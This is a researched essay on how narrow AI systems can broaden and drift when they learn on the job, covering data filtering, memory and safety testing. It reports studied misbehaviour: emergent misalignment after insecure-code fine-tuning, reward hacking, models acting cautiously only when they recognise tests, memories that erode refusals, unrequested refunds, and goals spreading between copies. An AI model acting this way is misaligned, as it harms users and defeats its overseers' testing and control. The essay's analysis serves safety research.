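They trained small networks on strings of ones and zeros. In each of four easy tasks, the network had to work out whether the number of ones in four particular positions was odd or even. The hard task asked the same question about all 16 of those positions together. The network had to discover which of 64 positions mattered. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the answers to the easy tasks, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, the answer to the hard task is

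$$y=p_1\oplus p_2\oplus p_3\oplus p_4$$

where ⊕ means adding and keeping only whether the total is odd. A network that can do the easy tasks therefore has to combine just four answers, while a network that has never seen them has to find all 16 positions at once.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the hard task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. Of the 40 they trained on a mixture of all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one, usually within 200 million examples. The broader data made the narrow skill learnable because the easy tasks were steps towards it.

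They call the task fairly contrived and say it's unclear how often real jobs have this structure. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to train on a broad collection of text. But some work records probably have a similar gap. If ordinary software handles a company's simple insurance claims, an AI system will get only the difficult ones, and it may not learn much from them if it starts from nothing. Its supplier then has a good reason to start with a general model, which would give the product broad knowledge before it's deployed.

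An owner could try to narrow a broad network afterwards. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of these tasks, then removed the neurons that mattered least to one family. In many cases, a little more training recovered some skill at the other family, because the network had spread both skills across the same neurons. They had more success when they kept training on the wanted tasks with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero. In the network they examined most closely, the unwanted skill then didn't come back at any level of pruning. So further training can make a network narrower if the training objective includes that, but a company that rewards its system only for doing the job well isn't training for narrowness.

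It's less clear that this works for language models. Michaud and colleagues pruned a version of Llama with about a billion parameters to specialise it in Python code, and retraining recovered much of its lost performance. But removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. The team tested the pruned models only on Python, so a model that looked like a specialist may still have kept many other abilities.

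### What work records contain

The format of a system's experience limits how broad its abilities can become. A year of clicks could teach Kuaishou's advertising model a lot about what people buy, but the model can output only advertisement codes, so it can't explain how to break into a computer.

Text is different because people at work don't keep to one subject. A repair ticket might include a mechanic's phone number, the password for a control panel and a complaint about a supplier. Knoche imagines companies paying for a model that trains continually on their code, internal documents, public Slack messages and industry news. He expects it could end up with more institutional context than any single employee. Even if a company bought such a model only to help with programming, the model's knowledge would not be narrow.

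How much a system picks up from stray mentions will depend on how many there are and how easily it learns from them. *Deep Ignorance* gives some idea of the quantities for facts that a model never learned.

### How long can missing knowledge stay missing?

The models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest filter, O'Brien and colleagues listed terms associated with biological threats and removed documents that contained at least two of them, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The models performed no worse on unrelated subjects.

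O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the removed subjects, using about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models were resistant to this training for all 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model usually fail within several hundred steps.

The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so an attacker could easily train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. They also point out that their models are small by current standards, that they tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and that a better attack might have succeeded.

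How quickly a system learns a missing subject from its work depends largely on how much of that work involves the subject. Suppose one token in a thousand does. A product that trains on 5 billion tokens a day from all its customers would get 300 million relevant tokens in 60 days. An assistant in one factory that trains on 10 million tokens a day would need about 82 years to reach the same total. These numbers are illustrative. The experiment stopped at 300 million tokens, so that figure isn't a known limit. Scattered mentions may also teach a model less than a concentrated course would. Still, a product that pools experience from many customers could learn the missing subject much sooner than one that learns in a single workplace.

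A quicker way around the filter is to supply the missing information in the input, which requires no training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the input included the relevant abstract. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights but left the models able to read a passage and find an answer in it. Circuit breaking made this harder for the models, but no defence withstood extra training combined with a supplied abstract.

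The test shows that the models could find facts in a text, which is much easier than using them to carry out a project. Without a memory, the models would also lose those facts when the session ended. But if a system saves the abstract, or a summary of it, it can use the missing knowledge in every later task. A frozen model can therefore gain access to a subject its developer deliberately left out, as long as it can read and someone or something adds material on that subject to its notes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that a person could feed the material to a learning system one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a single large training set.

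Filtering training data works less well on behaviour than on facts. Removing toxic text has not reliably stopped models from producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise facts from a few documents to answer a question about virology, but needs no particular fact to be abusive. The same difference may help explain how training on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour in areas the training didn't cover.

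### Narrow training, wide changes in behaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then sometimes gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. A similar model trained on secure code didn't behave this way.

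The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions the original researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 models with published weights. They trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, and had both complete 240 sentences. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after someone they trusted betrayed them. DeepSeek-V3.1's secure-code copy wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while its insecure-code copy wrote about tracking the person down with a gun. Another language model scored the completions, and Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as affected if the difference between its two copies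 was statistically significant.

Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) showed the effect in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, the effect increased with model size (correlation 0.67), mainly because of the models above 200 billion parameters.

The misalignment also appeared late. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that the models had learned, on average, 93% of the task before their behaviour elsewhere got significantly worse. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the task performance. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o during training, so they reduced its learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment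 and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Early stopping is an awkward remedy for a system that learns on the job, because the system is supposed to keep learning after it becomes good at its work. Its owner would have to test each update for changes outside the job, and pause learning when the system stops improving at the job. A better learning schedule may not solve the problem either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run that stayed better aligned while fitting the training data equally well.

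Insecure code may also be a relatively mild trigger. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 got worse on the sentence test, and stopping training early couldn't prevent this without losing more than 10% of the task performance. But many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, as does bad medical advice, so the overlap between the training task and the test may account for part of this result. Only seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test.

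In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark called EMERGE to separate these possibilities. It has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For each training set, they left out test items on the same subject as the training data. They also measured whether the model had become less capable, since a confused answer can look like a harmful one. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways.

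For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. Narrow training alone therefore didn't cause the problem, which is reassuring for a system that learns from competent, honest work. However, Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmless fine-tuning made some models slightly more likely to respond harmfully. They also cite one in which the effect came from training on reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task properly.

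Reward hacking is a realistic risk at work, as Cursor found when its programming agent, Composer, learned to issue invalid commands. Jackson and colleagues don't report any change in Composer's behaviour outside programming. But after release, the examples and rewards a model learns from come from the job instead of being chosen by a developer. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people paid by the hour becoming less honest about how they spend their time.

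Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have wide effects, but the models in these experiments already contained broad knowledge. DeepSeek-V3.1's knowledge of guns, for example, predated its training on insecure code. A model trained only on advertisement codes has no comparable knowledge of violence or deception. The risk is therefore greatest for products that use a broad model for a narrow purpose. A small model may be safer than a large one, but limiting the size of the update gives little protection. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments that produced emergent misalignment with the simplest possible adapter, which is a tiny fraction of a model's weights.

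### Knowledge that passes between frozen models

A system can also become broader by reading what another system has learned. Tablan and colleagues tested this in the simulated bank. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each built a memory from corrections. The researchers then froze both memories and let each model read the other's, without changing either model's weights.

| Model | Average success with no memory | Average success with the other model's memory | Gain (95% interval) |
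| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 0.064 | 0.289 | 0.224 (0.160 to 0.289) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.248 | 0.314 | 0.066 (0.018 to 0.119) |

Mistral Large did better with Sonnet 5's memory than it had while building its own, when it averaged 0.170. Sonnet 5 also gained from the rules written by Mistral Large, a much weaker model, because the two had solved different tasks. While building its memory, Sonnet 5 had solved 49 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without help, while Mistral Large had solved only seven that Sonnet 5 never solved without help. Given the other model's memory, each model succeeded on the tasks it had never solved alone about 31% of the time, though Sonnet 5's figure is very uncertain because it is based on only seven tasks.

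Both models worked on the same 97 banking tasks, and the memories contained the correct actions for many of them. The experiment shows that knowledge can move between frozen models, but it doesn't show either model gaining a new domain. If the factory's pump assistant shared a memory with its payroll assistant, the same process could give each some knowledge of the other's subject. Sharing can also hurt performance. Tablan and colleagues cite work in which one model's memory made another perform worse than it did with no memory.

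Text memories are easy for people to inspect, but they're also easy to copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of several copies of Claude Code that read the same instruction file while working on one project. If one writes a bad habit into the file, the others can adopt it at once. An agent could also reproduce everything it has learned by copying its files, without access to any model's weights.

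### How to measure breadth over months

To find out whether a system has become wider, an owner could keep a copy from the first day and later give both versions the same tests. These would need to cover the job, neighbouring subjects, distant subjects and general behaviour. Let $b_d$ be the original's score in domain d and $a_d$ the later version's score. Across D domains outside the job, the average gain and the average loss are

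$$G=\frac{1}{D}\sum_d\max(0,\,a_d-b_d),\qquad L=\frac{1}{D}\sum_d\max(0,\,b_d-a_d)$$

It's important to keep G and L separate because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. If a system gains 30 points in network security and loses 30 in French, its average change across those two domains is zero, although it has become more dangerous and less useful to a translator. G and L are both 15.

Chance alone will make G larger than zero. If each version answers 400 different questions per domain and gets about half of them right, the scores in one domain can easily differ by 7 points in either direction even if nothing has changed. G will then average about 1.4 points. With 100 questions, the scores can easily differ by about 14 points. EMERGE has roughly 400 items for each behaviour and drops a behaviour when fewer than 100 remain. An owner can estimate this noise by testing the original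 twice.

Scores on existing subjects don't measure how well a system learns in general. To test that, the owner could give both versions the same short course in a subject new to both, such as the rules of an invented board game, and compare how much they improve. Brief extra training can also help reveal abilities still hidden in the weights, as with the biology knowledge that came back after training on Wikipedia articles.

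Testers should run the tests on a system with an external memory both with and without that memory attached, to show where any new knowledge is stored. They should also prevent the system from writing to the memory during the tests, or it will learn from the questions. Testing after months of real use has the advantage that the memory is real. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a developer testing before release can invent a memory of the right size but will find it much harder to imitate how months of entries build on each other.

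Existing experiments do parts of this. Domingues and colleagues tested models on subjects outside the training data, before and after training, but they trained each model only once on each dataset, in a single pass. Fallah and colleagues tested their defender after every 20 scenarios, always on the same kind of task. Tablan and colleagues checked whether memory disrupted what Mistral Large could already do. Of the 13 tasks it had solved at least once without memory, all from the same bank, it still solved 11 when it learned from verdicts and 10 when it learned from corrections, losses small enough to be due to chance.

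None of these experiments followed a system through months of real work. Companies with learning products could do this more easily, but Cursor's published results for Tab and Composer measure coding performance, such as how often programmers accept a suggestion. If Cursor has kept its old versions, it could test last year's and this month's on the same questions about subjects other than code. It would also need to check whether it had switched underlying models between the two, since that could change the system's breadth more than anything the system learned from programmers.

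## Which safety arguments for narrow AI fail when the system learns?

Arguments that narrow AI is safe usually rely on something it lacks, such as dangerous knowledge or a memory. Such an argument holds only if the system still lacks it after months of learning on the job. The table lists five common arguments and the often unstated premise behind each.

| Argument | Premise |
| --- | --- |
| The system doesn't know enough to do serious harm | Its work won't teach it what it lacks |
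| It has no memory, so it can't carry a plan from one session to the next | A system with frozen weights has nowhere to keep a record |
| The system in use is the one its developer tested | Nothing that affects its behaviour changes after the test |
| It can take only certain actions | Nobody will extend its permissions, and the permitted actions do little harm even when it misuses them |
| Narrow tools bring enough benefit that society doesn't need general AI | Companies will build and buy narrow tools when they could have general systems, or the law will make them |

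### Proposals to build tools instead of AGI

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes AI systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how many kinds of task they can do) and intelligence (how well they do them). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches or exceeds top human ability in all three. He wants governments to prevent AGI by capping the computing power that companies can use to train and run models, and by making developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties.

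*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, ranks systems as least risky when they have only one of three properties, which are autonomy, generality and high capability. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but not general or especially capable. A small language model is general, and the Go-playing system AlphaGo is highly capable at one thing. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but need much more careful management.

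Max Tegmark, who co-wrote *On the creation of narrow AI*, makes a similar proposal in *The Hopium Wars*. He defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. Companies could sell any tool that met national safety standards, as they can with medicines and aircraft, but they could not sell AGI until someone worked out how to control it. In a later talk, summarised in Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, he called controllable tools with one or two of the three properties "95% AI", and these include AlphaFold and self-driving cars.

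The idea of tool AI is older than either proposal. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term. His example was Google Maps, which plots a route and leaves the driving to the user.

Neither Aguirre nor Tegmark requires a tool to be narrow. Aguirre's version of tool AI can include general systems at a human level if people keep guaranteed control of them. But a regulator who judges a system by its properties needs those properties to stay roughly the same, and learning can change them. Aguirre defines narrow AI partly as AI that must be retrained before it can take on a new task. By that definition, Cursor Tab can keep learning and remain narrow, because it only gets better at the same task. The factory's pump assistant would stop being narrow if it picked up payroll work from the documents it read. It would become more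 autonomous if its owner, pleased with the results, stopped checking its work. A system could therefore acquire all three properties gradually, without anyone deciding to build AGI.

### Could its work teach it something dangerous?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the problem. CodeBot's weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some of those users are security researchers, who discuss software flaws for legitimate reasons. CodeBot learns more from these conversations about how to exploit the flaws, although nobody intended it to.

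An assistant that reads and remembers ordinary text can pick up dangerous knowledge on the job, even if its developer filtered its training data as O'Brien and colleagues did. If the assistant was built on a general model, it may have had much of that knowledge from the start. An advertising model that sees only clicks can't pick up such knowledge from them.

Some narrow systems are dangerous within their own subject. A model that only finds security flaws can do more damage as it improves, even if it learns nothing about any other subject. The argument that a narrow system is safe because of what it doesn't know therefore holds only if its subject is harmless and it can't learn other subjects from its experience.

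### Can a system without a memory carry out a plan?

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* argues that freezing a network's weights prevents it from taking over, because it can't form new memories. A frozen network can't carry out a multi-stage plan if "it doesn't know which steps it already completed". It can only respond to each prompt, so it can't develop a strategy to stop people from turning it off.

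Developers of programming agents had the same problem, since they wanted models with frozen weights to finish projects too long for one session. AI Engineer (2026) describes Anthropic's solution. Suppose a user asks for a new web browser. In the first session, the model turns the request into a file that lists the browser's features and whether each one passes its tests. It also creates a progress file, a start-up script and a code repository. The model doesn't remember earlier sessions, so it starts each later one by reading these records to find out which steps are complete.

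InfoQ (2026) quotes the practitioner Artem Bredikhin, who writes that for a long-running agent "every new context window is amnesia" and that the breakthrough was this kind of structure. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its input limit, so engineers added resets that cleared the input and made the agent start afresh.

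The argument therefore fails when an agent has external memory, even if its weights never change. Taking away the agent's notes wouldn't fully fix this, because unfinished work is also a record. An agent that opens a half-built program can see which parts exist and continue from there. To make an agent memoryless, its owner would have to stop it from ever reading anything it had changed, which would make it useless for most long projects. Even then, it could carry out a harmful plan short enough to fit into one session.

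The argument holds for AlphaFold 2, which keeps nothing between runs. But giving AlphaFold 2 a memory would not make it any more able to resist being turned off, because it cannot plan. The lack of memory would have been most reassuring in capable general models, and developers have already given many of those a memory.

### How long does a safety test stay valid?

When a government institute tests a frozen model, it tests the same weights that users will get, so its report describes the product until the next release. CodeBot's testers can't rely on this. Before release, they find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and follows good security practice. The Oxford initiative describes two ways those findings could become outdated, besides CodeBot's growing knowledge of software flaws.

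Learning could change CodeBot's behaviour in two ways, even without an attacker. First, CodeBot could become less willing to refuse. Users sometimes object to a refusal by saying they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies users, it will learn to give in when they push back. Second, it could learn to recognise tests, which tend to contain formal and systematic questions, and behave more cautiously during them than in ordinary use.

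The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the evaluation of such a system as having a half-life. A simple calculation gives a sense of what that could mean. If each update has a probability h of changing something that matters for safety, the chance that a test report still holds after n updates is

$$(1-h)^n$$

If h is 1%, the chance falls to half after 69 updates. That would take almost six years with monthly updates, but less than six days with an update every two hours, roughly how often Cursor can release a new version of Tab. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a monthly update includes much more learning and so has a higher h. A developer also has time to test a monthly update before releasing it.

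CodeBot learns through weight updates, which the initiative considers a bigger problem than memory because they are harder to undo. But a frozen model with a memory can also behave differently from the system its developer tested.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this with agents built on seven language models, without changing the models' weights. The agents first did harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household and stored what they learned. The researchers measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests before and after building up this memory. On all three sets of harmful requests, all seven models carried out more requests with the memory than without it.

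Input length alone can affect a model's behaviour, so the researchers also replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web requests that five of the models carried out.

| Model | No memory | Memory of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
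| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra instructions made little difference, so the effect came from the content of the memories. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the fact that every memory showed how to get something done and none showed when to decline. Giving GPT-4o more of these memories at a time made it less safe, although each was harmless by itself.

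Some of the change was an increase in competence, so the agents didn't necessarily become more willing to do harm. In the household tests, 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's changes from safe to unsafe happened mainly because the memory corrected formatting errors that had stopped it from completing the tasks. A harmful request that succeeds is dangerous either way, but making the model more cautious about what it agrees to do wouldn't fix this kind of failure.

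*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent went through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and summarised the strategies it had used. With these summaries in its input, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before the tasks. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. The models in both studies are no longer the newest, so current models may be affected more or less.

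### Why not test it again?

Cost is one obstacle to testing a learning system repeatedly. In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan points out that developers run extensive tests once, before release, and that current methods are too expensive to run all the time. In one of the talk's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company updates its own model every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

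Strict standards would make this harder. Tegmark wants AGI to meet quantitative safety guarantees like those for jet engines, which must fail less than 0.0001% of the time per hour. Suppose a regulator wanted a similar figure for an AI system, one serious failure per million tasks, and had no evidence except tests. If a system passes n representative tests without failing, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence comes from

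$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The system would have to pass about three million tests in a row. A frozen system needs to do this only once, but a system that updates daily would need to do it every day unless its developer had some other reason to believe that yesterday's results still applied. This is easier for narrow systems because software can often generate and grade their tests cheaply. Three million tests are realistic for a model that chooses advertisements, but not for an assistant whose work a doctor has to check.

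Repeated testing can also make the tests less reliable. Chan warns that a model may adapt to an evaluation it is given repeatedly, especially if it learns from the results. An owner can avoid most of this by testing a copy of the system and then deleting the copy. Deleting copies doesn't help if the developer keeps trying updates until one passes the same tests, because this favours updates that happen to do well on those questions.

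Chan suggests that metamorphic testing, an existing method, may still work on a system that changes. The tester changes the question in a way that shouldn't matter and checks that the answer stays the same, rather than comparing it with a fixed correct answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way day and night, and this test remains useful after the laws change. But a car that broke the speed limit equally often by day and by night would pass. Chan thinks such methods probably won't be enough by themselves.

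*Position* (2026), a paper on systems that learn from rewards, challenges the assumption that a fixed system is safer. It argues that drift either makes a fixed system unsafe or forces people to intervene, which has its own risks. It also suggests that a system that keeps learning could adapt to new safety rules without being retrained from scratch.

This reply is strong for jobs such as fraud detection, where last year's test results show only how a model handled last year's fraud, but much weaker for jobs with little drift. Periodic retraining also limits the risk that people will have to intervene, because developers can withhold a retrained model that fails its tests.

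### How a system's goals could change

Learning could also change what a system is trying to do. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes three ways this could happen. The essay is part of a 2026 sequence by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. The sequence is about agents built on language models, so the essay's arguments don't all apply equally to narrow systems.

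#### Learning the wrong lesson from the job

Once a system learns on the job, its developer can't control how it generalises from that experience. The essay compares this to sales staff who become more manipulative because manipulation works, and to people paid to attract attention who drift towards eye-catching but untrue material.

This applies fully to narrow systems because it requires no general reasoning. A model that recommends news stories and learns from clicks can come to favour misleading headlines without any concept of truth. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings, so it starts offering refunds to people who haven't asked for them.

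Shao and colleagues tested leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each model received a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, the models chose what had previously earned good feedback over what served the user or the business. In one case, a user had been shot, and the medical assistant offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the records by hand to test for this problem, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often it would occur at work.

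The agent may simply be copying what worked before rather than pursuing a new goal, but the result for customers is much the same. If the product is built on a broad model, the change could also affect its behavior outside the job, as happened in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

#### Reflecting on its own values

People sometimes replace many moral intuitions with one simpler principle. Someone who starts with ordinary views about kindness and fairness may become a utilitarian, for example, and reach conclusions that would once have shocked them. The essay argues that an AI agent could do something similar. It might notice that being helpful conflicts with being honest and decide that one always comes first. Its developer might also encourage it to reflect. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic hopes that Claude will, on reflection, endorse the values described there.

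A model without memory loses any such conclusion when the session ends, while one that learns can keep it. The essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree about whether reflection on goals would cause this kind of change, and it supports the claim more with argument than with evidence.

Kuaishou's advertising model can't reflect on its values, since it can only output advertisement codes. A claims assistant built on a general language model could, but insurance claims would give it few occasions to do so. A smaller problem is more likely. If its instructions ask for both speed and fairness, the assistant might write itself a note that speed comes first, and then apply that note to every later claim.

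#### Spreading from one copy to another

Goals, like bad habits, could spread through a shared memory or shared weight updates. The essay draws on Alex Mallen's argument that some values are especially likely to spread. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that value on to future copies, unlike an agent that only wants to finish its task. As a partial precedent, some chatbot personas persuaded users to post prompts online, which other people then used to recreate the same persona.

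Deliberate spreading of this kind requires an agent that can communicate and knows that other copies exist, so it's not a realistic concern for a model that estimates the thickness of silicon wafers. But narrow systems can still spread faults by accident. All Cursor Tab users receive the same model, so a fault it learns from some of them reaches everyone at the next release. A supplier could prevent this by keeping what the model learns from each customer separate, but would then lose the benefit of pooling their experience.

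In the essay's worst case, an agent goes through all three processes in turn. It picks up a bad goal from its work, broadens it through reflection and passes it on to other agents. A narrow system built from scratch is unlikely to get past the first step. A specialist product built on a general model could in principle go further, especially if it shares a memory with other agents.

### Do readable memories make learning safer?

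The same essay also gives reasons why learning could help with safety. If an agent stores its lessons as text, people have more to inspect, and they can filter what it keeps instead of everything it sees. A reader comments that what an agent chooses to remember may be a better guide to its values than what it writes for users, because those choices are harder to fake. When an agent makes a mistake in a new situation, its owner may be able to correct it quickly and permanently.

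In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, every task the agents remembered was harmless, so a reviewer who read the entries one at a time would have had no reason to remove any of them. The refund agent's memory could likewise consist entirely of true statements about customers who received refunds and left good ratings. Reading a memory works well for finding an explicit bad rule, such as the claims assistant's note that speed comes first, but the owner also has to test how the agent behaves with the whole memory attached.

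Adding examples of refusals to the memory reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests.

### Action limits still work, unless permissions grow

Other software can prevent a program from writing to a database, whatever the program's goals have become. An action limit like this doesn't depend on the state of the model, so it still works however the model learns. This makes the argument from action limits the most robust of the five, provided that the limits stay in place.

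Owners have good reasons to relax the requirement that a person approve each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that Anthropic examined millions of interactions and found that experienced users of its programming agent often stopped approving each step. The longest unsupervised sessions grew to more than 40 minutes. These users also interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong, so they were still supervising it, but they let it act first and corrected it afterwards. That doesn't work for actions that nobody can undo. A system that visibly improves at its job will probably earn this trust faster than one that doesn't.

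An agent that can write and run programs can also extend its own abilities. Shao and colleagues tested agents that make and reuse their own tools. Agents built on leading models of the time created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases. When the agents looked for tools online, they failed to recognise and reject malicious ones almost 93% of the time. An owner who limits what an agent can do therefore has to limit which tools it can create or install.

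A fixed limit can still allow harm. The customer-service agent in the refund example had permission to give refunds but gave too many. If it can refund up to $50 per conversation and handles 2,000 conversations a day, it could lose the company up to $100,000 a day. If the company's payment software also caps total refunds at $5,000 a day, the company can lose no more than that, and it doesn't need to know what the agent has learned.

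The Keep The Future Human chapter calls for guarantees of this type. It defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that probability. The payment cap comes close, because ordinary software enforces it and engineers can inspect that software. Aguirre hopes developers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that a complex AI system has certain properties, such as that a person can always shut it down. At present, such proofs are possible only for quite short programs and simple properties.

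Advice is harder to limit. A system that can only write text has no direct effects, but people may act on what it writes. Google Maps doesn't steer cars, but a bad route can send thousands of drivers down the same narrow street. If a medical assistant learns to reassure everyone because patients rate reassurance highly, stopping it from prescribing drugs doesn't protect a patient who decides to stay at home after being reassured.

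### Are narrow tools enough?

The last argument is that society can get most of the benefits of AI without AGI. Tegmark writes that tools can do almost everything people are excited about using AI for, including making roads safer and improving medicine. *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* adds automated production and cures for most diseases, and says a specialised system like AlphaFold is worth much more to humanity than language models. Aguirre concedes that some cures would take longer to arrive without AGI, which he calls a real drawback. He thinks the delay is worth accepting because people can still build AGI later if they find a safe way, but can't reverse a catastrophe.

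If anything, on-the-job learning strengthens the claim that narrow tools can do a lot of good, because a narrow tool that learns is often more useful than one that doesn't. The difficulty is that companies may not be content with narrow tools, even ones that learn.

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* predicts that once people realise narrow systems do almost everything they want, nobody will bother with AGI, even after someone has proved that it's possible. This prediction depends entirely on narrow systems being commercially viable, and the market evidence for that is mixed at best. Narrow systems do well with click records and sensor data, but most specialist products for text work are built on general models.

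Aguirre and Tegmark don't make this prediction. Aguirre believes companies are already racing to build AGI because they want to automate human work, and that only governments can stop them. He expects tools to remain an enormous industry under the limits he proposes, as companies invest in making smaller systems better and more specialised.

The commercial viability of narrow AI still matters to a proposal that relies on law, because it determines how much companies would lose by obeying. Companies have little reason to fight a ban on general systems if a system that learns any job is worth only slightly more to customers than a set of narrow tools. If it's worth many times more, they will lobby against the ban, move to countries without one, or describe their general systems as narrow tools.

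Patel's account of what makes employees valuable suggests that the difference could be large. An employer would pay a lot for a system that can learn a whole job, because it could save the wages of the person who does the job now. Aguirre counts the wholesale replacement of workers among the harms his proposal is meant to prevent. Narrow tools could therefore bring enough benefit to society while companies still had a strong reason to buy something more general.

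## Can a narrow system learn on the job and keep its limits?

A supplier that wants its narrow tool to stay competitive can let it learn while restricting what it learns from, where the lessons are stored and when they take effect. The table compares four designs. Its speeds and costs are judgements based on the systems described so far.

| Design | What it learns | How soon a lesson takes effect | Main cost | Limit it preserves |
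| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central learning with frozen releases | Patterns that many customers share | At the next release, hours to months later | Testing each release | Customers only get versions that the supplier has tested |
| Readable memory for one domain | Rules and cases that people can put into words | Within minutes, or about a day with human review | Reviewing entries | The weights stay as tested, and people can read and delete what the system adds |
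| Removable module for one customer | Habits and skills specific to that customer | Once there is enough data, often weeks | A separate test for each customer | Lessons stay with one customer, and removing the module restores the tested model |
| Weight updates within a tested bound | Anything in the incoming data | At once, or after an automatic test | Repeated tests and stored old versions | Measured behaviour is within a set range at each test |

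### Learning in one place and working in another

Central learning is the design closest to what Drexler (2019) proposes in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argues that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. In a person, the same brain learns a task and performs it, so an employee who has mastered one job can usually start learning another. An AI developer can separate the two by having a training system do the learning and releasing a product that only performs the task. Drexler considers this separation crucial to understanding how people could control AI.

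His example of how well this can work is self-driving vehicles. Every car can contribute its experience to one central training process and receive the result. Pooling speeds up development and spreads the cost over all the cars. In this scheme, upgrades and feedback from use are ordinary stages of development, alongside training and testing, so a product can gain new abilities without modifying itself. Cursor Tab works roughly like this.

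Drexler's design limits a product's task more than its knowledge. He argues that a translation system can safely draw on extensive knowledge of the world and will translate better with it. His proposal therefore doesn't support the argument that a system is safe because of what it doesn't know.

The central training system may also become very broad. If a supplier serves fifty trades, each of its products can stay narrow while the supplier accumulates experience from all fifty. Drexler accepts this. His services include one that develops new services, both narrow and broad, and he presents the whole collection as a form of general intelligence. A regulator who inspected only the products would miss most of what such a supplier could do.

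### Changing weights without losing the original

A removable module suits lessons that a customer doesn't want to share. The usual form is the adapter that Fallah and colleagues used. If W is a table of weights in the original model, with d rows and d columns, the adapted model uses

$$W'=W+BA$$

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. Training changes only A and B. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, they contain 65,536 numbers, against almost 16.8 million in W.

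Mistakes are reversible because the adapter, BA, can be deleted, but that doesn't keep the system narrow while the adapter is attached. Even a tiny adapter can cause emergent misalignment. The supplier also has to test every customer's version. With 500 customers and monthly updates, it would have to test 6,000 adapters a year.

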